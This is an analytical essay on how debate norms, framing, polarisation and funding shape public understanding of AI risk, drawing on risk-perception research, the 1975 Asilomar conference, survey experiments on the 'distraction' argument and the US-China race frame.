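# How debate norms shape public understanding of AI risk: framing, polarisation, capture and calibration

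## What the AI risk debate is and what can go wrong with it

The AI risk debate is the public argument over what harm artificial intelligence could do, how likely that harm is, and how companies and governments should respond. It covers present harms, which AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, fraud, surveillance and lost work. It also covers existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Computer scientists, company heads, investors, philosophers and campaigners take part, and politicians have joined them in growing numbers since 2023.

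Few people outside the field can check claims about AI risk. An engineer who thinks a bridge is unsafe can point to other bridges that fell, but nobody can point to earlier extinctions caused by AI. To judge how worried to be, the public therefore depends on the people who argue about AI risk and on their debate norms, or the expectations they share about how to make, challenge and report claims. When those norms work badly, the public can get a distorted picture of the danger even if every participant is sincere.

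### Who is arguing

Texas Public Radio's September 2026 guide, *The AI safety debate is confusing*, sorts the participants into six groups. The list is a fair place to start, though the groups are less distinct than a list makes them appear.

Effective accelerationists hold that AI will advance medicine, raise living standards and take over dangerous work, so every delay means deaths the technology would have prevented. According to Xataka's *Racionalistas, altruistas eficaces y aceleracionistas*, a Spanish account of Silicon Valley's factions, the movement began in 2022 with a few anonymous accounts on X, and its name parodies effective altruism. The technology right shares the optimism and adds that China will lead if the United States slows down. Its best-known voices include David Sacks, formerly the White House adviser on AI, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Members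 of both groups also think that heavy regulation protects the few companies rich enough to comply with it, a concern about power that outsiders often miss. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It*, a newsletter article hostile to the safety movement, presents open competition as the alternative to rule by a small class of gatekeepers.

The populist right is part of Donald Trump's coalition but distrusts the companies he has allied himself with. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson warn of lost jobs, danger to children, the political influence of technology firms, and threats to religious and social tradition. Bannon wants slower development, a national regulator, and an end to Chinese access to American AI.

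People who fear catastrophe argue that developers may build systems more capable than any human before they know how to give those systems the goals they intend. They say such a system could harm people without hating them, simply because they stood in its way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, has made this case for two decades. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks, became its most prominent advocates after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with them, thinks the danger is overblown.

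Effective altruists begin by asking where a charitable donation of a given size does the most good. The movement took shape in Oxford around 2009, and its early answers included mosquito nets against malaria. Many members later reasoned that if future generations count as much as the present one, preventing extinction saves more lives than any other cause, and they made AI their top priority. The movement funds much of the previous group's research.

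AI ethics researchers study the harm done by systems already in use. Facial recognition and hiring software can reproduce the prejudices in their training data, and employers and governments can use AI to exploit workers or watch citizens. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left the company in 2020 in a dispute over her paper on the faults of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. SBS's *인공지능 전쟁에 참전한 세력들 모두가 추구하는 그것*, a Korean essay from October 2023, cites low-paid contractors in Kenya who worked for OpenAI as another example, and notes that many leaders of this group are women, people of colour or members of sexual minorities. Some of these researchers argue that talk of a future superintelligence distracts from such harms.

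The last group thinks both the hopes and the fears are inflated. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, named this view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity and the internet did, because firms, hospitals and courts are slow to adopt new ways of working. They think this will give people time to deal with the dangers by familiar means.

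Other observers group the participants differently. Texas Public Radio lists Yudkowsky among the effective altruists, whereas Xataka puts him with the rationalists, a community that grew up around his blog LessWrong and its aim of reasoning better. The Standard's *Doomers and boosters* describes two camps and a cautious middle, and places Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, among the "doomers", a word that opponents mostly use in derision. Amodei is hard to place in any grouping because he both warns about the technology and sells it, which his critics call hypocrisy.

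### From the open letters to the 2026 elections

The debate took its present public form in the spring of 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. A week later Kahn (2023) reported in Fortune that it had more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the count eventually passed 31,000. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced that Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Andreessen replied that year with an essay on why AI would save the world and a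 manifesto that listed existential risk among its enemies. In November OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, with the votes of two directors linked to effective altruism, and he returned within five days. In 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario of how superintelligence could lead to human extinction by the mid-2030s, and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became a bestseller. By 2026 the dispute had become part of the campaign for the American congressional elections. A fund backed by Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised more than 75 million dollars to oppose regulation, while Anthropic had given 20 million to the other side. In September, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic in public protest, Amodei and other company heads themselves called for a slowdown.

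### Why people with the same facts disagree about a risk

Ignorance explains some of this conflict, but less than one might expect. The psychologist Paul Slovic spent much of his career studying why public fears do not match death rates. He and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards on a range of qualities and found that two clusters mattered most. The first was dread. People fear a hazard more when they cannot control it, did not choose it, and can imagine it killing many at once. The second was novelty, which covers hazards that are new, invisible or slow to show their effects. Experts judged risk more by the expected number of deaths. Advanced AI, as those who fear catastrophe describe it, would score high on both clusters. That does not make the fear a mistake, since dread also responds to things a death count leaves out, such as whether anyone could undo the damage.

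In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky examined how groups, rather than individuals, choose which dangers to worry about. They observed that nobody can attend to every danger, so every society must select. One of their examples was a people in Zaire who lived with fever, leprosy, ulcers and parasites but singled out barrenness, bronchitis and lightning for worry. Douglas and Wildavsky claimed that groups select the dangers that help to hold them together. In their view, a small voluntary movement can always fall apart, and belief in a corrupt outside world and a vast, irreversible threat gives its members a reason to stay. The large institutions at the centre of society expect the future to resemble the past and play such threats down.

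This theory is easy to apply to a close-knit community that expects the end of the world, or to a company that expects next year to look like this one, but explaining why a group fears something leaves open whether the thing is dangerous. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books raised an objection in 1982 that applies here too. Among the Hima, cattle herders in Uganda, a person who has eaten vegetables must fast before drinking milk, because the Hima believe the cows will otherwise suffer. The vegetables do the cows no harm, whereas most industrial pollutants do cause discomfort or disease, and the theory does not account for that difference. The reviewer added that the book, which ended by favouring strong central institutions, could just as well have concluded that a world of fast-changing technology needs alarmed groups at its edges to force attention to new dangers.

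The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his collaborators tested the idea in experiments. They used the term "cultural cognition" for people's tendency to form beliefs about a risk that fit their values. For example, people who admire commerce more readily believe that industry is safe than people who blame commerce for inequality. In *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008) tested for this tendency using nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, because most Americans had no settled view on it.

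Polls had shown that the few people who knew about nanotechnology liked it. Some researchers inferred that the rest would come to like it as they learned more. The published version of the study, *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), calls this the familiarity hypothesis. In December 2006 Kahan and colleagues questioned 1,862 American adults online. About 1,500 of them read only a two-sentence definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read, in random order, one paragraph on possible benefits, such as better treatments for disease, and one on possible risks, such as harm from breathing in the particles. Everyone then rated whether the benefits outweighed the risks on a four-point scale, where higher scores meant more benefit relative to risk. Thirty further questions placed each person on two scales of values, from hierarchical to egalitarian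 and from individualist to communitarian.

Among those who had read only the definition, hierarchical individualists averaged 2.65 and egalitarian communitarians 2.73, a difference too small to mean anything. Among those who had read the balanced paragraphs, the averages were 2.81 and 2.57, which is 0.16 higher for the first group and 0.16 lower for the second. The average for the whole sample hardly moved, from 2.66 to 2.65, so a pollster who looked only at that figure would have concluded that the information had no effect.

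Kahan and colleagues called this strong confirmation. The effect is in the direction their theory predicts, but it is small on a one-to-four scale, it rests on about 350 informed readers divided among four types, and it was significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test. Their result on familiarity is at least as useful. Of the people who already knew something about nanotechnology, 81% thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of the others. But those who knew about it also worried less about nuclear power, mad cow disease, private guns and gay marriage, which learning about nanotechnology would not explain. Prior dispositions, including individualism, had probably made these people both curious about the technology and less worried about risk.

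*Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) describes a follow-up study in which researchers attributed the arguments to invented experts. Participants tended to side with the expert whose values seemed to match their own, whichever position that expert took. When people saw experts who shared their values on both sides, their views converged. An attempt to please everybody with a message that presented nanotechnology as a profitable way to clean up the environment failed. Kahan and Rejeski warned that fictional experts in a survey are very different from real experts in a real dispute.

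There are more basic doubts about the theory. *The Evolving Field of Risk Communication*, a 2020 review, reports the complaint that the theory never clearly defines culture and conflates it with values, worldviews and political ideology. The theory also describes members of the public who have only minutes to spend on a subject, and people who have spent years on AI may disagree for other reasons. *Why They Disagree* (2025) maps the arguments that leading optimists and pessimists made on Lex Fridman's podcast about extinction, jobs and human relationships. They disagreed mainly about what causes what, about forecasts, and about what they meant by intelligence and control, and less about moral questions. The reasons they gave in public may not be why they hold their views, but the analysis is evidence against treating every opinion on AI as an expression of identity.

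Knowledge might still matter among experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI researchers and found that those least familiar with the ideas of AI safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability a person gives to such an outcome.) The unworried researchers may not have met the arguments. The nanotechnology study suggests another explanation, that people who already worry about catastrophe may be more likely to read about it. A survey taken at one moment cannot separate the two, so the inference that familiarity causes concern is open to the same objection as the inference that familiarity reassures people.

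### Frames, polarisation, capture and calibration

A frame is a way of describing an issue that selects some aspects and so suggests what the problem is, who caused it and what to do about it. Describing AI as a race with China, for example, suggests that slowing down would be a mistake. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) draws on interviews with 57 AI professionals and an analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. It reports rival frames on three questions: whether people design AI or it emerges from scale, whether it is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to speed it up or slow it down. Nobody can discuss AI without some frame, but framing becomes a problem when one frame crowds out the others and people stop noticing that they have chosen it.

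Polarisation occurs when people's opinions move towards opposed positions along group lines, often with growing dislike between the groups. One symptom is that people's votes predict their views on a technical question that has no logical connection to how they vote. Such divisions also have effects outside the debate because rival interpretations of AI can harden into coalitions and policy demands, as Jedlička (2026) points out in *Why do we need social singularity?*.

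Capture happens when a debate or a regulator comes to serve one interest or circle at the public's expense. Every camp suspects another of it. Accelerationists accuse those who fear catastrophe of fronting for companies that want regulation to crush their rivals, and the Korean essay, written from a standpoint much closer to AI ethics, likewise treats the whole quarrel as a struggle over power and resources. Nearly everyone involved has money, status or a career at stake, so a motive is easy to find. To establish capture, a critic must also show that the interest changed what people said, heard or decided.

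A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Calibration is judged over many forecasts, so a single failed prediction does not show that a forecaster was badly calibrated. The concept is hard to apply directly to an event that can happen only once and might leave no survivors to check the forecast.

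Disagreement is different from these problems, and a healthy debate needs it, because people rarely find the errors in a view that everyone around them holds. Hinton and LeCun won the same prize for related work, but they expect different things from the AI systems it led to. This is fine as long as each can say what evidence would change his mind and outsiders can hear both. It would be a sign of an unhealthy debate if their followers adopted their conclusions without their reasons, or if one of them could no longer get a hearing.

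A single statement can serve as evidence, a signal of membership and advertising at once. Sam Altman signed the extinction statement of May 2023 while his company was selling ChatGPT. Readers can take his signature as evidence, because he knew the technology better than most people and a manufacturer who admits a danger seems to speak against his own interest. The signature also signals membership in a group. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that the statement's preamble described such concerns as difficult to voice, and a public list of eminent names shows hesitant people that they would be in good company. The signature may also be advertising, since a product that could end the world must be powerful. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked whether the warning was a marketing ploy. In 2026 The Dossier made the same charge against Anthropic's warnings, which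 it said could help to hype a share sale, but it granted that most people who issue such warnings believe them.

These readings are compatible, since a sincere warning can also help sell a product. Bengio was an academic and Hinton had left Google, so the commercial motive explains their signatures less well than Altman's. A warning is also better evidence of belief when the speaker sacrifices something for it, for example by delaying a product or losing a job. But even complete sincerity would show only what the signatories believed. The sentence they signed gives no probability or date for extinction, so no later event could show whether they had judged the odds well.

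## Framing, and whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

The extinction statement of May 2023 listed AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It could instead have compared AI to asbestos, which companies kept selling for decades after doctors had linked it to disease, or to the steam engine. Each comparison is defensible, but they suggest different remedies: treaties for a weapon, liability and compensation for a poisonous product, and patience for an engine. Within days, critics objected that the signatories were drawing attention away from people AI was already harming. Whether they were right depends partly on how framing works, which researchers have studied for decades, and partly on where attention and money went after 2023.

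### What a frame does

In 1993, the communication scholar Robert Entman gave the standard definition of a frame as a selective description. He wrote that the selection can promote a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. His example was the Cold War frame in American foreign news. Reporters who used it presented civil wars as the problem, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned them as godless aggressors and implied that the United States should back the other side. A dispute over land might have explained the same war equally well, but readers could not consider that explanation if they never heard about the dispute.

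An equivalence frame changes the wording but not the facts. In the best-known experiment, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, participants chose between two programmes against a disease that threatened to kill 600 people. One programme had a certain result and the other was a gamble with the same average result. When the description said the certain programme would save 200 people, 72% chose it. When it said 400 people would die, 22% chose it. Since 200 survivors out of 600 means 400 deaths, anyone whose choice depends on the wording is being inconsistent. A 5% chance of extinction and a 95% chance of survival are likewise the same forecast.

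An emphasis frame changes which facts the audience hears. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, ran an experiment with 2,142 Americans, using messages that presented AI's effect on the environment as either good or bad. The positive messages made people more optimistic about that effect, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for technology that uses AI. These people may have been reasoning well, because they had learned something relevant. Critics of an emphasis frame therefore have to show that it left out something important, not just that it changed minds.

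Nearly all disputes over how to describe AI are about emphasis. Pollsters also have to choose what to emphasise. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) asked only about the country's leadership in AI, and 72% of Americans rated it at six or more out of ten. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* made voters choose between leadership and stricter rules, and most preferred stricter rules.

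### Asilomar, 1975

In February 1975 some 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how research on recombinant DNA could go ahead. The technique, which joins DNA from different organisms, was about three years old. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues had called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments. They feared that a common gut bacterium might carry genes for drug resistance or genes from tumour viruses out of the laboratory. The meeting agreed to replace the halt with precautions that matched the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need stronger physical barriers and weaker bacteria, bred to die outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health based its 1976 guidelines on this scheme.

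The organisers had defined the problem as an accidental escape, so the remedy was better containment, and biologists were the obvious people to design it. They had left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that year that scientists were making public policy in private. The historian Susan Wright later argued that by reducing the issue to laboratory hazards, the biologists turned a political question about who would control the technology, and for what purposes, into a technical one that only they could answer. The omission of weapons looks worse in hindsight because the Soviet Union had just set up a secret programme that went on to use genetic engineering to make germs more dangerous.

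Berg defended the agenda as a deliberate choice, because the meeting lasted less than four days, laboratories were waiting for an answer, and the alteration of human genes was still speculative. It also helps his case that an international treaty against biological weapons already existed, and that the biologists could write rules for their own laboratories but could not inspect Soviet ones. A narrow question also allowed people who disagreed about much else to reach a decision. The wider questions remained open to later debate. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held public hearings on Harvard's plans for a recombinant DNA laboratory, and a presidential commission took up human genetic engineering a few years later.

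The defence works well for the meeting itself but less well for the years that followed, because the scheme agreed at Asilomar shaped what American regulators asked about, and containment remained their main concern. Whether a narrow frame does harm depends a good deal on whether someone else with enough authority to act takes up the issues it leaves out.

### Four ways to describe AI

People who warn of extinction define the problem as loss of control, blame the developers who risk it, and want governments to slow or stop their work. Because extinction would affect everyone alike, this framing leaves little room to ask who gains from AI and who is harmed by it. Müller and Spielkamp also argue, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, that once people take the arrival of superintelligence for granted, they stop asking what sort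 of AI they want and who should build it, and ask only how to align it with human values. This criticism fits researchers who expect to build superintelligence and hope to make it safe, but not Yudkowsky or the signatories of the pause letter, who insist that people can choose not to build it.

Advocates who start from present harms see AI as a product that companies sell and a tool that employers and governments use on people. They want audits, enforceable rights and someone to hold liable. Their great advantage is evidence, since victims can testify and journalists can check what happened. But insisting on such evidence makes it hard to recognise a danger that has no precedent. Nobody had fallen ill from recombinant DNA in 1974, so a strict version of this standard would have given Berg no reason to call for a halt. Müller and Spielkamp do accept that long-term risks matter. They describe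 a path to disaster in which rights violations weaken democracies until governments can no longer act together against any grave threat, and consider it about as plausible as the loss of control that others fear.

Both descriptions come mostly from rich countries. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither is adequate for the global South. It cites disinformation campaigns in Kenya that predate today's chatbots, and says that wealthy people who worry about future suffering can remain ignorant of suffering already under way.

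Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as a normal technology, which draws attention to how slowly technologies are adopted. This is a useful corrective to the idea that a new model changes the world on the day of its release. But some uses don't depend on slow-moving institutions. A criminal can use AI to break into a hospital's network whether or not the hospital has adopted AI itself, and AI companies can adopt their own products as fast as they make them. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that societies have coped with criminals and accidents before. That is true, but the answer assumes that new ones will arrive at a pace people can match.

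Politicians in Washington often describe AI as a race with China. In this framing, the problem is that a rival may pull ahead, the cause is whatever slows American companies down, and the remedy is to move faster. This is close to Entman's Cold War example, with China as the opponent. People who adopt it can easily overlook that a serious accident in either country could hurt both.

### The distraction argument

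*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, is one of the fullest statements of the argument that talk of extinction does harm. Three of them were academics in Montreal and the fourth was a vice president at Google, so AI ethics researchers are not the only people who make the argument. Before ChatGPT was released, an expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had already warned that vivid stories of superintelligence are easy to talk about, but that this does not make them the greatest risk. A House of Lords committee later told policymakers not to let exaggerated fears of an apocalypse distract them from cyber attacks, terrorist content and disinformation.

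The distraction argument has four premises: attention is limited, talk of extinction takes a large share of it, that share would otherwise go to present harms, and policy follows attention. The conclusion is that present harms go unregulated.

Attention is limited, but the amount that goes to AI is not fixed. Richards and colleagues say that governments pass only so many laws in a year, researchers have only so many hours, and funders must choose. They add that people take cues from one another about what to attend to, so small shifts can grow. But attention to AI rose steeply after the release of ChatGPT, and a newspaper that runs a story about extinction may drop one about football instead of one about biased hiring software.

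Counting can show whether extinction takes a large share of public attention to AI. Establishing where that attention would otherwise have gone is much harder, because it requires a comparison with a world in which the open letters never appeared. Alarm about one danger of AI might even make people more alert to the others. Policy sometimes follows attention, but legislators also settle many subjects that the public ignores. Organised interests have more influence in those cases, which would be bad for the victims of present harms whatever had distracted the public.

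The distraction argument also assumes that extinction is unlikely, because if it were likely, diverting attention to it would be sensible. Richards and colleagues therefore argue that it is extremely unlikely. They say AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, and an economy that could run without people would take so long to build that there would be many chances to intervene. They liken the contrary view to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs everything else however improbable it is. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a *Nature* editorial that had urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday, defends the more modest principle that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. This principle applies when the loss is very large, even if not infinite, and its probability is not tiny. The two sides disagree about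 the probability.

Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher, who write on the ethics of technology, distinguished in 2023 between assessing a risk and the politics of that risk. Assessing a risk means estimating how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The politics of a risk concerns the effects of talking about it, such as who gains authority, which research gets money and which laws stall. The distraction argument is about the politics. Proving that talk of extinction deprives other causes of resources would not change the probability of extinction. Nor would every warning about extinction do good just because extinction was likely.

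Sætra and Danaher suggested that both camps plot the risks on a single chart of likelihood and impact. The camps could then decide, as companies do, whether to tolerate each risk, reduce it, pass it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. A company might acknowledge the risk of extinction and tolerate it for the time being. Sætra and Danaher also saw why some critics would refuse. These critics think that choosing which risks to measure is already a political act, so for them, putting extinction on the chart concedes the main point.

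Richards and colleagues also argue that rules meant to address one danger can make another worse. A ban on publishing the inner workings of powerful models might keep the models out of dangerous hands, but it would also make them harder for outsiders to examine and could protect the largest companies from competition. This argument is about the content of the rules, not public attention, so measurements of public concern cannot answer it.

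### What happens when people read about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction argument on individual readers. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in tone.

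Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various existential risks, immediate risks and benefits, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how great its impact would be. If talk of extinction distracts people, those who read about it should give immediate risks lower ratings than the control group. The table shows the average difference from the control group. An asterisk marks a difference that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing 69 hypotheses across the three studies.

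| Rating, after reading about extinction | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale 1 to 5) | +0.28* | not reported | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (scale 1 to 5) | +0.18* | not reported | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (scale 1 to 10) | not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (scale 1 to 10) | not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

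People who read headlines about extinction thought AI more capable of causing it. Their ratings of immediate harm mostly rose slightly or stayed the same, and in the first study they rose significantly. The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the rated impact of immediate harm in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. Study 3 did not replicate it. The published P value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 in either direction on the Study 3 figure, so a true fall of 0.42 under those conditions is unlikely. In every group, people thought AI more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

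This is good evidence against the simplest form of the distraction argument, in which a reader who worries about extinction stops worrying about bias. It is weaker evidence against the form that Richards and colleagues put forward. Their argument assumes scarcity, but a rating scale lets participants give every danger the highest score. The questionnaire also reminded participants of the immediate harms by asking about them, a reminder that a distracted person outside the experiment would not get. Finally, participants read five headlines once, so the experiment doesn't show what a year of such headlines would do.

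Hoes's comment in the University of Zurich article *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* is more careful than the title. She says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. That leaves open whether it does so when people have to divide a fixed number of pages, grants or hearings.

### A test that made people choose

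*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) made respondents choose between warnings about AI, to find out which would move Americans to sign a petition or contact a representative. It tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 people each answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Because respondents could not call every message compelling, their answers give an order of preference.

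Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while people more often rejected those about inequality and mental health. Existential risk ranked last overall and was the weakest or second weakest theme in most age and political groups. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of the six themes. A single message about a chatbot therapist that made someone doubt what was real lowered the average for mental health. This shows how much can depend on wording when a theme has only three messages.

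Trippenbach and colleagues measured how well messages mobilise people, not how accurate they are. A message about jobs may move people because they can picture losing one, whether or not AI is likely to take it. The method also yields only relative scores, so it cannot show whether even the highest-scoring message would lead anyone to act. The team were campaigners; the lead author works for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI, and a co-author works for a communications agency. They say that warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, and they hope that public anger over jobs and children will produce safety tests, audits and liability rules that also guard against catastrophe. They admit that it might produce only age limits on chatbots.

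Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about present harms will serve the effort to prevent extinction, which reverses the distraction argument. Their data also give reason to doubt that extinction has captured the public's imagination. Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the statement appeared in May 2023, but from a very low base. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported that a 16-year-old in California had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. The researchers rightly treat search data as a rough guide, but the data suggest that a present harm led people to look up regulation.

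### Newsrooms, funders and legislatures

A message that fails with the public could still succeed with editors, donors or senators, and the distraction argument is mainly about their attention.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined English-language news articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024, and found 16,312 that reported some harm or risk from AI. Of these, 50.6% mentioned what the paper calls societal risks, chiefly economic damage and political deception, and 32.9% mentioned legal and rights-related risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Existential risks appeared in 7.24%. Environmental risks appeared in only 1.86%, so they are more plausibly neglected than the societal and legal risks.

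A language model sorted the articles with modest accuracy. The researchers kept only categories in which the model found at least 70% of the cases that human readers identified, so the true share for existential risk could be nearer 10%. The sample also excludes articles behind paywalls. More seriously, the figures combine nearly three years of coverage and give a front-page story the same weight as a short item inside, so extinction could have crowded out other subjects in the spring of 2023, when the open letters appeared. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a follow-up by the same team, has no separate category for extinction, but it also found economic, social and environmental harm well ahead of failures of AI systems in American coverage, at 37.3% of articles against 20.0%. These figures make it hard to argue that extinction dominated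 the news about AI's dangers for long.

The distraction argument is strongest on funding, because money granted to one group is money another did not get. Müller and Spielkamp say that concern for the far future attracts outsized resources, and point to the $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, had put into AI safety research. The sum is large, but it does not show that work on discrimination or surveillance lost funding, since a foundation devoted to preventing catastrophes might otherwise have spent the money on pandemics.

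Some funding for work on present harms grew over the same period. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, after a 2021 grant of $0.57 million over five years. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI, democracy and workers' rights. The total seems to have been growing, but we can't tell from these figures what the campaigners would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction. The sums are also tiny compared with what companies spend on building AI.

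The evidence from governments is mixed. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four discussions of risk dealt with misuse of the most powerful models, unpredictable leaps in their abilities and loss of control. The fourth covered bias, crime and election interference together. The government defended this much as Berg had, by saying that other bodies were already working on those subjects. The defence had some merit in this case. Two days before the summit opened, President Joe Biden had signed an executive order that dealt with discrimination, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic misuse. Talk of extinction was at its height that year, yet the main American policy on AI still addressed present harms.

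In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Ten of the witnesses represented the technology industry. Three ideas recurred: that AI would bring tremendous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and that America should develop it in its own way to stay ahead of other countries. Altman told the senators that future systems, but not current ones, might help to cure cancer. At a later hearing the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's productive uses without that qualification. He also thought superhuman AI might be only a few years away, yet dismissed a pause because he did not believe one would happen.

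Leach, a critic of the industry, chose these themes herself and did not count how often each occurred, so another reader of the same transcripts might have stressed the warnings that several witnesses gave. Still, in her account the senators set present harms aside because they expected great benefits and thought AI inevitable, which suggests that talk of extinction was not the cause. Those two beliefs also worked against the people who feared extinction. Even Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had signed the pause letter, told the subcommittee that success in building AI with general human abilities would be worth at least 14 quadrillion dollars.

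### The race with China

The fate of Biden's order supports the same conclusion. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. According to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, David Sacks defended the decision by saying that the order had restricted American companies without regard to whether China would restrict its own. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) gives further examples, including Senator Ted Cruz's remark that the way to beat China is to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with European rules. In 2024, opponents of a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models warned that it would let China take the lead. This argument works equally well against rules on discrimination and rules on catastrophe, since both take time and money to obey.

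People who see a race have a serious case. If advanced AI gives a lasting military advantage to whoever has it first, a democracy that slows down alone may hand that advantage to a dictatorship. Amodei, who fears catastrophe, has argued along these lines, and so has Andreessen, who does not. But people who agree that there is a race can still disagree about how to win it. The Biden administration cited the race as a reason to keep advanced chips out of China, while Sacks cited it as a reason to sell them, so that the world would depend on American technology. People who share the goal of winning may not notice that they still have to argue for their policy.

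The frame also makes it easy to assume that China wants what Silicon Valley wants. Transformer reports that China's main AI strategy never mentions human-level or superhuman AI, and concentrates on spreading existing applications through industry. China's five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will explore ways of developing general AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also observes that China is not obviously trying, at least in public, to reach superintelligence before the United States. However, a government with such a plan might well keep it secret, and the heads of several Chinese companies do say that they are pursuing human-level AI. Transformer declares an interest, since its main funder is the former Open Philanthropy, but its account does not flatter that funder. It names groups that the foundation supported among those that brought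 the race into Biden's policy.

The race metaphor also implies a finishing line, but an author in Lawfare, a national security publication, can find none short of conquering the other country. And because knowledge leaks, a leader who speeds up often helps the followers catch up, which is the opposite of what the metaphor suggests. The most serious charge is that calling AI development a race could make it one, because each government has a reason to race if it believes the other is racing.

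There is little evidence on how the race frame affects ordinary people. The fullest experiment is in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of a 2019 report on American attitudes to AI. Participants read one of three short news articles or none. The first article quoted a security official who wanted heavy investment to stay ahead of China. The second quoted Elon Musk on the danger that an arms race would end in catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning and quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. Participants then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI, and whether it should work with China to avoid an arms race even if that weakened its own lead.

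Only the Musk article made a clear difference, reducing support for military investment by 27%. The call to stay ahead of China changed little. However, the experiment could not measure the overall effect of the race frame, because all participants, including those who read no article, had first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. Many participants did not see military investment and cooperation with China as alternatives. The correlation between support for the two was only −0.05, and 29% of those who favoured cooperation also favoured more military investment.

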